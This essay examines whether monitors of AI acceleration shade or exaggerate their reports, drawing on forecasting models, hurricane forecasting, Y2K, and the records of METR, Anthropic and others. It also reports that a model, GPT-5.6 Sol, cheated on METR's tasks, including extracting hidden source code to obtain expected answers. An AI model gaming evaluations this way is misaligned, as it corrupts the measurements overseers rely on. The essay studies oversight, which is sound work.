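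The tests show that forecasters revised their forecasts too little at each step, but not why. Someone who sincerely underestimates the importance of news produces the same pattern as someone who fears looking inconsistent. Noise makes forecasts move too much, so a forecaster who is cautious but also careless could pass the tests.

The main advantage of this test for AI monitors is that it doesn't require knowing the true size of AI acceleration. It does require successive estimates of one fixed quantity, such as the average factor for 2026, because an honest monitor's estimates of the current factor could rise every quarter if acceleration itself were rising. If a monitor revised its figure every quarter and moved halfway each time, a standard statistical test would need about four years of revisions to have an even chance of detecting it.

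### Hurricane tracks

Forecasters rarely say that they limit their revisions to protect their reputation, but those at the US National Hurricane Center do. The Center publishes a new forecast of each storm's track every six hours. *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction* (Zelinsky and Pasch, 2023), a set of training slides by two of its forecasters, explains that the previous official forecast strongly constrains the next one. A big change can damage credibility if the forecasters then have to go back to the original track, so they normally change the forecast in small increments. The slides describe the Center's philosophy as "better to lag events a little bit than to be going back and forth". An earlier presentation by colleagues, *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011), gives the rule as "Don't Make Any Sudden Moves! (unless you really, really have to)".

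Both presentations use Hurricane Dennis, in July 2005, to show why. The official forecast put landfall at the western end of Florida. Six hours later the computer models shifted sharply west, toward New Orleans, but the forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. Within another twelve hours most of the models had shifted back east, leaving the official track near the middle of them and very close to the path Dennis took. Teachers choose examples that worked, so this one does not show how often small changes turn out better.

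An honest forecaster would do some of this damping anyway. Each run of a model contains errors, and the previous forecast may reflect evidence that the new run handles badly, so the best estimate should usually move less than the models do. Damping distorts the forecast only when forecasters move the published track less than their own best estimate has moved. In the August 2011 advisories for Hurricane Irene that Berg and Brown reproduce, the Center shifted its track east three times in twelve hours, and the first and third shifts stopped short of the average of the models. Excessive damping would look like this, but honest revisions would also produce three moves in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

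The practice doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) reports that the official forecasts are at least as good as the best models in both accuracy and consistency. It adds that the forecasts have to keep their continuity to maintain public confidence.

Public confidence matters for safety as well as for the Center's reputation. *Spare change* (2015), a paper on revised forecasts, notes that emergency managers base plans on early forecasts and have to change those plans repeatedly as new forecasts arrive, and that users may lose trust in forecasts that keep changing. If people would ignore a track that had flipped twice, damping could save lives. The case for damping is weaker for a monitor of AI progress, whose readers usually have weeks to study the reasons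 for a change.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its published forecasts in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was named after the year its writers considered most likely, but the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median at 2028. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. In the spring of 2026 it moved its dates earlier, undoing part of the delay.

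The reception of the first change shows what a monitor risks by revising openly. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had pushed back his timeline for AI possibly destroying humanity, and noted that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed the original scenario as fiction. Readers who compared the new dates with the year in the scenario's title, rather than with the forecasters' earlier medians, would also have thought the change larger than it was.

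A monitor that cared only about appearing consistent would probably not have published a delay of about three years in its forecast and then partly reversed it within months. Hurricane forecasters try to avoid such reversals. But two revisions are almost no evidence of whether the group revises too little or too much, because an honest forecaster's second revision reverses the first about half the time, and a forecaster who overreacts to each new result would reverse direction even more often.

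### Speaking early or waiting

Monitors can also choose when to make their first prediction. Waiting gives them time to learn more, but evaluators may take an early prediction as a sign that the monitor already knew something.

Smirnov and Starkov study this choice in a model with two kinds of analyst, experts and quacks. An expert may learn the answer to a yes-or-no question before it becomes public, but a quack never does. Analysts know which kind they are, but evaluators don't. Each analyst can make one prediction, at any time, and cares about their reputation before and after the truth comes out.

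Consider a version with two periods. Half of analysts are experts, and both answers are equally likely. An expert has a 30% chance of discovering the answer in the first period and, failing that, a 30% chance in the second. Experts report as soon as they know and otherwise stay silent. Quacks sometimes guess, just often enough that guessing and staying silent pay them equally well. If the reward for reputation rises with the square of the odds that an analyst is an expert, evaluators should put the chance of expertise at these levels, starting from 50%:

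| What the analyst does | Before the truth is known | If the prediction was right | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in the first period | 48% | 64% | 0% |
| Predicts in the second period | 45% | 62% | 0% |
| Stays silent | 51% after one period, 54% after two | – | – |

An expert who knows the answer early will report it at once only if a correct early prediction is rewarded more than a correct late one. Quacks, however, must be equally willing to guess early or late. Since a late guess is rewarded less even when it is right, they will wait only if staying silent gives them a better reputation in the meantime. So any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation at first, and a late prediction lowers it more.

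Under these conditions, quacks would guess only if the very best reputations were worth far more than good ones, as in a market with a few superstars. Smirnov and Starkov find that where the rewards are more even, predictions can be made on only one date, when a prediction may immediately improve an analyst's reputation.

Smirnov and Starkov cite studies of earnings forecasts that have repeatedly found earlier forecasts to be more informative. The usual explanation is that later analysts copy earlier ones, but their model produces the same pattern with only one analyst. The opposite pattern is also possible in theory, since competent analysts might take their time while those with little to learn forecast first.

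People who publish dates for the arrival of powerful AI face something like this gamble. The model fits estimates of AI acceleration less well, because a correct prediction improves a forecaster's reputation only once the truth is known. If nobody ever settles the size of AI acceleration, a monitor that speaks up may lose reputation at first and never gain any for being right.

### Reports that affect whether anyone checks

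A monitor can sometimes influence whether anyone finds out if its advice was right. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of an adviser who tells an investor not to fund a start-up. If nobody funds it, nobody learns whether it would have made money, so the adviser is never held accountable for the advice. A referee who persuades a journal to reject a paper is in the same position.

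In their model, an expert with evidence on a yes-or-no question makes a report, and evaluators learn more about the truth if the report leads them to think "yes" is likely. This could easily apply to AI acceleration. Legislators may demand a laboratory's internal data if a monitor warns that the factor has reached 2, but they will probably turn to something else if the monitor says it hasn't.

Suppose half of monitors are good, with evidence that is right 90% of the time, and the other half have evidence that is right 60% of the time. No monitor knows which kind it is. People think there is a 40% chance that the factor has reached 2. The monitor's evidence indicates that it has, so the monitor should put the chance at 67%. The table shows the average probability that evaluators will assign to the monitor being good if they believe it is honest.

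| | The truth always comes out | The truth comes out only after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor warns** | 47% | 47% |
| **The monitor says there is no cause for alarm** | 33% | 53% |

Warning is best for the monitor's reputation when the truth always comes out. But if only a warning triggers an investigation, the monitor protects its reputation better by giving false reassurance. Nobody will check the reassurance, and evaluators will assume it was probably right because it agreed with what they already thought.

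If the truth always came out, this monitor could report honestly whenever the prior was between 25% and 75%, the same range as in the earlier yes-or-no case. If only warnings lead to checks, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. Camara and Dupuis conclude that experts communicate less when the prior is low. For a monitor of AI progress, that is when few people expect the danger. Outside the honest range, evaluators can learn nothing from the report, even if it is a sincere reassurance.

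Camara and Dupuis's second result, which they call the guru effect, is that a better reputation can make an expert less credible. In the example, suppose that legislators will investigate if they think there is at least a 25% chance that the factor has reached 2. After a reassurance from a monitor whose evidence is right 75% of the time on average, they would put the chance at 18% and not investigate. If the monitor's evidence were right only 65% of the time, they would put the chance at 26% and investigate anyway. The less reputable monitor can't prevent an investigation, so it has no reason to lie.

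A second monitor can encourage honest reporting or prevent it. The reputable monitor in the example would warn if it expected another honest monitor of the same quality to report at the same time, because the other's warning would probably trigger an investigation anyway. With two of the less reputable monitors, neither could prevent an investigation alone, but two reassurances together would, which is just enough to make it impossible for both to report honestly. Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that competition makes no difference depended on evaluators learning the truth whatever the experts said.

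The outlook is better if monitors know their own ability. Camara and Dupuis show that good experts can then be honest whatever the prior, and only poor ones misreport. Many AI monitors also publish detailed evidence, which outsiders can examine even if no legislator acts. But the basic worry remains plausible, because hardly anyone has a reason to pay for an investigation after a reassuring report.

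### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning can also make the truth harder to find, because when a precaution works, it is hard to tell whether it was needed. This reverses the incentive in Camara and Dupuis's model. Where people already expect danger, a monitor could issue a warning that contradicts its own evidence, counting on the precaution to make the mistake hard to detect.

That strategy works only if evaluators remember that the precaution may have prevented the event. In the example from the section on false alarms, evaluators think a monitor is 70% likely to be good. A good monitor warns on 17% of all occasions and a poor one on half of them, so the warning alone should lower their confidence to 44%. If everyone then takes a precaution that is certain to work, the quiet outcome adds no information, and their confidence should stay at 44%. If they count the quiet outcome as a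 false alarm, their confidence will fall to 32%.

The year-2000 computer problem is the best-known case. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments made repairs before the deadline, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at between $300 billion and $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

People still disagree about whether the spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of it was wasted, because countries and small organizations that had done little to prepare fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. Defenders of the repairs reply that those that did little relied less on old custom-built software and received corrected versions of standard programs that customers elsewhere had paid for. If so, they fared well partly because others had spent the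 money.

Some systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Failures like this show that the danger was real, but not that it justified the whole cost. Repairing systems at banks, power companies and hospitals was probably worthwhile, while many organizations probably paid for checks they didn't need. People who call the entire episode a false alarm are treating the success of the repairs as evidence that they were unnecessary.

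Engineers could at least find out what would have happened without repairs, by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and watching whether it failed. No such test exists for a warning about AI acceleration. Suppose a monitor warns that the factor will reach 2 within a year, and the laboratories respond by limiting how much of their research they hand over to AI. If the factor then stays at 1.7, critics will be able to point to a wrong forecast, and the monitor will be unable to show them what would have happened without the limits.

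## What the record of AI monitors shows

Nobody has established the true size of AI acceleration, so we can't check monitors' figures against it. But monitors have explained how they reached those figures, contradicted one another in public, and forecast benchmark scores that soon became known. We can use this record to test some common accusations made against them.

### Evaluators that decline to give one number

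METR needs the good opinion of its donors, of other researchers and of the laboratories that give it access to their models. If it raised a false alarm, any laboratory it had criticized could bring up the mistake for years. Failing to warn of a real danger would do more damage to an organization that exists to give early warning, but people are less likely to discover that kind of mistake. In the short run, a false alarm is probably the greater risk to METR.

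In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

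| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. (11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.)

METR could have played down the result by publishing only the 11.3-hour estimate and pointing out that this was its standard method, or sought headlines by leading with the 270-hour estimate. It instead published all three estimates and explained why they differed, which is hard to reconcile with either motive.

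METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable at software and research tasks than the best existing models. Because its own measurement was poor, it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Suppose the trend predicted a time horizon of 16 hours, give or take one doubling. The wide interval around the 71-hour estimate implies a typical error of about two and a half doublings. An honest monitor would then give that estimate a weight of only 14% and conclude that the time horizon was about 20 hours. This calculation is rough because the interval is lopsided, but it shows that an honest monitor could see a figure of 71 hours and still report that nothing unusual had happened.

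OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. So we can't rule out that the arrangement influenced what METR wrote before the review.

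METR has contradicted laboratories when it thought they were wrong. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disputed whether they had crossed the early-warning threshold. A monitor that only wanted to please its hosts or alarm its readers would probably not have published both judgements.

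METR's November estimate of acceleration is the best test of whether it biases its estimates toward what people expect, because the result was surprising. In the spring, the writer Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR nonetheless concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice the earlier rate.

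Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reported METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's model development came from the use of AI, which would make AI acceleration about 1.8. If anything, that figure is further from the prior than the public evidence justifies. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with the same 80% share, gives a signal of about 1.7. Combined with the prior from the running example (1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4), that signal supports an honest report of only about 1.5.

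A more obvious explanation for this gap is that METR was also relying on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, though exaggeration is possible. Mowshowitz thinks the redacted case is the stronger one. METR also volunteered reasons to doubt its benchmark estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. It would have given a narrower range if it were trying to impress readers with the quality of its evidence.

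The UK AI Security Institute answers to ministers, who may have staked their own credibility on its advice. According to a factsheet, a report by the AI Security Institute (2025) is meant to "cut through hype and misinformation". A false alarm would be especially embarrassing for an institute with that aim, although missing a real threat could leave the government unprepared for a wave of cyberattacks.

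The AI Security Institute measures the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded that trend. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said it was "too early to tell" whether this was the start of a faster trend.

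The researchers had good reasons for this caution. Only six of their tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results could not show how much more it could do. They also had only a few models from which to estimate a trend. They noted that a bigger set of long tasks might raise or lower their estimates.

The institute's figures are too low because it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) per task. In larger simulated attacks, but not here, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it still expects more to help. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the researchers can't calculate a time horizon. They explained this, so other researchers can allow for it, but a minister who reads only the headline figure may not know to.

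The institute's successive estimates have also all moved toward faster growth, as they would if it revised too little each time. But a run this short is very weak evidence of that, and progress itself may have been speeding up.

Refusing to commit can still protect a reputation, because a monitor that always calls the evidence unclear will never be wrong. We can distinguish this from honest uncertainty by checking whether the monitor publishes enough for others to reach a conclusion, and whether it commits once its evidence improves. METR's and the institute's caution looks mostly honest, because both published their figures and METR committed to an estimate five months later, when it had better data.

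### Laboratories, and the charge that fear sells

Investors, customers, regulators and employees all judge a laboratory, and they don't all want to hear the same thing. A high figure for AI acceleration could please investors, but it could also alarm regulators or oblige the laboratory to take costly precautions under its own safety policy. The same company can therefore have material interests in reporting both a high figure and a low one.

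In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

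Over the same period, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to a summary of its August risk report in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company's September system card also reported no sustained doubling in speed, although Mowshowitz notes that it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

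The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so a jump from 1% to 26% is compatible with a factor below 2. If Claude did the 26% it leads instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The overall factor depends mainly on the larger share of work that people and Claude do together. Suppose Claude makes the work it leads five times as fast, collaboration covers another 64%, and the last 10% gets no help. The overall factor is then about 1.55 if collaboration makes work 1.3 times as fast, and about 2.1 if it makes work twice as fast.

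Both statements could be true. But Anthropic can choose which one to emphasize, and a company can mislead people with only true numbers by putting the most convenient one in the headline. Some of Anthropic's choices were unflattering, however. It reported that only about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week went to safety. When computing advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that computing as capability work, which made the safety share look smaller.

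Some critics think that laboratories exaggerate the danger of their products to sell them. In September, Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the American housing crash, called the laboratories' proposal to slow down "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argued that a company that calls its technology a threat to humanity is also telling investors how powerful it is. He also argued that a slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese and open-source competitors that are catching up.

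Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commissioner, made a point related to the second argument when he warned against using antitrust law to let large AI companies coordinate in ways that shut out cheaper rivals. His objection can hold even if the companies' warnings are true and sincere, since a company could be right about a danger and still propose a remedy that benefits it.

The claim that companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors is easier to test, and the evidence so far counts against it. Anthropic reported less acceleration than an independent evaluator found, whereas it should have reported more if it were inflating its technology's power. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions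 matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

This is only one comparison, and the threshold gave Anthropic a reason to report a low figure whatever it told investors. A company could exaggerate in speeches and understate in compliance documents.

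Other replies to Burry are weaker. Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risks for years before the current debate, which shows that it didn't invent the warnings for a share sale, but a company can also profit from warnings it sincerely believes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of the company's focus on safety. This looks like a sacrifice, but Burry took the delay as another advertisement for the technology's power. If he counts both a share sale and the lack of one as support for his theory, neither is evidence for it.

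Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. If frightening people were good marketing, we might expect more companies to do it. But Huang's view is no more disinterested than Altman's, because Nvidia sells the chips that laboratories use to build new models, and a slowdown would reduce its sales.

### Forecasters who were wrong in opposite directions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI laboratories about imminent superintelligence. The panel's published figures are mostly medians, which aren't attributed to individual members, so members probably have little to fear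 from either kind of error.

On questions with an early answer, forecasters have tended to expect too little.

| Forecast | When they made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022 | 2021 | About 13% | 50% |
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

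The MATH forecast came from a contest organized by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and the other two are the panel experts' median answers. The experts expected the programming score to reach 33% at the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

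That conclusion may be right, but the programming score is weaker evidence than it seems. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three of them. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 12% to 62%.

The time-horizon forecast is more revealing because it implies a growth rate. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The AI Security Institute estimated from METR's data that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, a rate that would have given about 6 hours by December. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow down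 a lot. METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview nearly reached the year-end forecast before the survey closed.

It seems more likely that the experts sincerely expected the trend to slow than that they shaded their forecasts toward a familiar view, although shading would produce the same pattern. Their individual answers are hidden in a median, and the institute has announced that it hopes to identify the most accurate panelists, which should encourage boldness if anything. Experts don't always underestimate progress. In mid-2022 Steinhardt registered predictions for the following year, and the results were close to the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for a test of general knowledge.

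The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. When it graded the early predictions in *AI 2027*, it found that events had moved more slowly than the scenario. That error fits the contest theory of exaggeration, but the project published the unflattering grade itself and, as an earlier section described, revised its dates in both directions. More recently, Mowshowitz has read METR's November estimate of acceleration as several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule. If he is right, the scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on another, which is hard to explain by a constant wish to exaggerate.

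How forecasters present their results can also distort them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, complained about a Forecasting Research Institute blog post summarizing when its panel expected AI to overtake human forecasters. Good Judgment objected to the word "bullish" and thought the full report was more nuanced. The company has an obvious interest in the value of human forecasters. Even so, many more people read a summary than a full report, so attention is likely to distort the summary before the full report.

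### An insider's resignation

Lab employees have information that outside monitors lack, but they also have more to lose. Their employers can fire them, their colleagues can shun them, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's success. A false alarm is therefore risky for someone who stays. An employee who resigns has already accepted some of these losses and may gain a large audience.

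Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts.

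In an unusual response from inside Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment science (how to make AI systems behave as people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that two current employees had agreed with Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Sceptics repeated the marketing charge, though Coxon had already denied that the fear was a stunt.

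His finances support him on this point. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. If he had wanted to profit by making Anthropic sound powerful, he could have waited two months for his shares. He may still have wanted attention or the approval of other worried researchers. But he gave up the shares before his warning reached 100 million people, and he could not have been confident that it would.

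His factual claims were more limited than the headlines. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. "Could kill us all" gives no probability, so people who put the chance at 2% or 60% could both agree with it, and nobody can score it as a forecast unless the worst happens.

The public also hears from an unrepresentative group of insiders. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and their level of worry follows a bell curve, the most worried will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. That person is much more likely to resign in public than a colleague with typical views. Hubinger's reply is therefore in some ways better evidence than Coxon's posts, because Hubinger agreed despite having a senior job to protect.

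Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If so, they shade their public statements, understating what they believe to protect their reputations, which is the opposite of the marketing charge. This is one man's account of conversations that nobody else can check, but it fits the fear of criticism that AI researchers reported in Caviola's survey.

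### Have AI warners already cried wolf?

Critics also often say that people who warn about AI have done so before and been wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount the warnings because companies keep releasing systems and the world hasn't ended. To assess this criticism, we need to know what the people who gave the warnings predicted.

| Year | Source | What they claimed or asked for | What has happened |
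|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, on GPT-2 | People might use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation | OpenAI released it nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse |
| 2023 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nobody paused, and no catastrophe followed, but the letter hadn't forecast one by any date |
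| 2023 | Statement from the Center for AI Safety | The risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | The statement gave no date or probability |
| 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *TIME* | Building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would probably kill everyone | Nobody has clearly built such a system |
| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | The period runs from 2028 to 2043 |

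Only the warning about GPT-2 is old enough and specific enough to judge. OpenAI was worried about misleading text, not catastrophe, and it admitted when it withheld the model that it was not sure this was the right decision. People who cite GPT-2 as a failed prophecy of doom exaggerate what OpenAI claimed. The warning was arguably still a false alarm, but the delay may have prevented some misuse, and people have since used stronger models for all three purposes that worried OpenAI.

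The critics have a stronger case when they point to proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed audits and strict security for models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already exceeded that limit with Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, and nothing terrible came of it. But calling for precautions above a limit is not the same as predicting disaster there, just as requiring seat belts doesn't mean predicting that every journey will end in a crash. Critics also accuse the activist group StopAI of having claimed that models above the same limit could cause a sudden extinction. If it did, that would be the closest thing to a false alarm about catastrophe.

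Someone who gives no date or probability avoids the charge of crying wolf because the warning can't be tested, but this also means they can't be shown to be right. If the warners have made few testable predictions, their lack of failed ones should therefore make us neither more nor less confident in their judgement.

The forecasts of benchmark scores don't show that the people warning about AI were right either. Experts on the panel expected too little progress, but most of them hadn't issued the warnings. Fast progress on a programming test seems to weaken one common reason for dismissing the danger, that the technology is improving slowly, but it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

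### What would reveal a monitor's motive

A figure that proves too low may come from shading or copying, but it may also come from misreading a trend or, as in the running example, from honest use of weak evidence. A figure that proves too high may come from a wish for fame, a commercial interest, overconfidence or bad luck. The direction of a monitor's error is therefore not enough to show bad faith.

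Comparing named and anonymous answers would help most, because the two should differ only if people care what others think. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group to sign their estimates of AI acceleration and let the other half stay anonymous. If signing moved the average by 0.2, and individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.4, they would need about 63 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Far fewer organizations than that monitor AI acceleration, but the Forecasting Research Institute could easily run the experiment, since 264 of its experts and superforecasters completed both its first and its eighth survey. A difference would show that signing affects answers, but not which half was closer to the truth, because people may also take less care over anonymous answers.

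Comparing private and public statements could test Coxon's claim about executives. For example, METR gave Anthropic an unredacted report of about 100 pages, so anyone who saw both versions could check whether the public one was calmer or more alarming than the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to find out what the company knows. But private documents can be biased too. An employee who writes a frightening memo may want a bigger budget, and people who expect a subpoena will write more carefully.

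The record of AI forecasts is too short to test whether forecasters tend to guess too low. The Forecasting Research Institute has named four benchmarks on which they did. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, all four would be too low one time in sixteen. But the errors aren't independent, since one generation of better models raises every score at once. Researchers are also more likely to write about surprising results than about accurate forecasts, so a fair test would include every question the forecasters have answered.

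The panel's repeated surveys also allow the test based on revisions. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the same experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.2 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. One upward revision doesn't prove that they absorb news too slowly, but if the same people raised their forecasts again in each of the next several surveys, they probably do. Even then, the revisions wouldn't show that they were protecting their reputations unless people who answered anonymously changed their minds faster.

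## Ways of judging monitors that reward honest reports

Evaluators can rarely find out why a monitor misreported, but they can change what it gains from misreporting. Most changes that weaken one distortion don't reduce the others, or make them worse.

### Scoring the size of the error

A monitor benefits from shading its report because evaluators use the report to infer its evidence. Evaluators could instead announce in advance that they will judge the monitor only by the gap between its published figure and the truth. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the monitor's best strategy is then to publish its honest estimate. In the running example, a monitor with evidence for 2.0 believes AI acceleration is about 1.6, so a report of 1.6 has the smallest expected error. Reporting 1.4 would increase the expected error without helping the monitor, since evaluators no longer use the report to infer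 the evidence.

The hard part for the funder is keeping its promise to judge monitors by their scores. Suppose the true factor is 1.6. Monitor A had evidence for 2.0, published 1.6 and gets a perfect score. Monitor B had evidence for 1.5, published 1.35 and was wrong by 0.25. A funder who knows the formula for honest reports can work out that B's evidence was only 0.1 from the truth, while A's was 0.4 away. B looks like the better source for next year, so the funder has a good reason to ignore the scores. Monitors who expect this will go back to shading their reports.

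A funder can bind itself by writing the score into a grant agreement, but it can't bind journalists, employers or other funders. The commitment doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example of a monitor that cared about both accuracy and reputation, a stable rule preserved all the monitor's information as long as reputation had less than an eighth of the weight of accuracy. But it would be hard for a grant to make payment for accuracy matter to the monitor more than eight times as much as everyone's opinion of its evidence.

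The score should also penalize errors in both directions equally. Evaluators who worry about misses might want to penalize an estimate that is too low four times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The monitor in the running example would then get its best expected score by publishing 1.84, a figure it thinks has an 80% chance of being too high. Evaluators who want honest estimates should leave the relative harm of misses and false alarms out of the score, and let the audience consider it when deciding what to do.

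### A score for probabilities

When a monitor publishes a probability, evaluators need a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by publishing what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the published probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

In the running example, the monitor thinks there is an 8% chance that AI acceleration has passed a factor of 2, and everyone else thinks the chance is 2%. The table compares three figures the monitor could publish.

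| Published chance | Score if the factor has passed 2 | Score if it hasn't | Score the monitor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (what everyone expected) | 0.960 | 0.000 | 0.077 |
| 8% (honest) | 0.846 | 0.006 | 0.074 |
| 30% (exaggerated) | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.122 |

A monitor gets the best expected score by publishing the probability it believes, but hiding a small risk worsens that score only slightly. The expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between the published probability and the believed one. If a monitor believes a risk is 8% but publishes 2%, its expected score is only 5% worse, which it might readily accept if it is afraid of looking alarmist.

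A logarithmic score is stricter. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to what happened, so a monitor that believes 8% but publishes 2% makes its expected penalty 19% worse. But a monitor that publishes 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and its average stays infinite however well it forecasts afterward. The logarithmic score is probably still the better choice for warnings about rare disasters, as long as nobody is allowed to publish exactly 0%.

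### Rankings and short records

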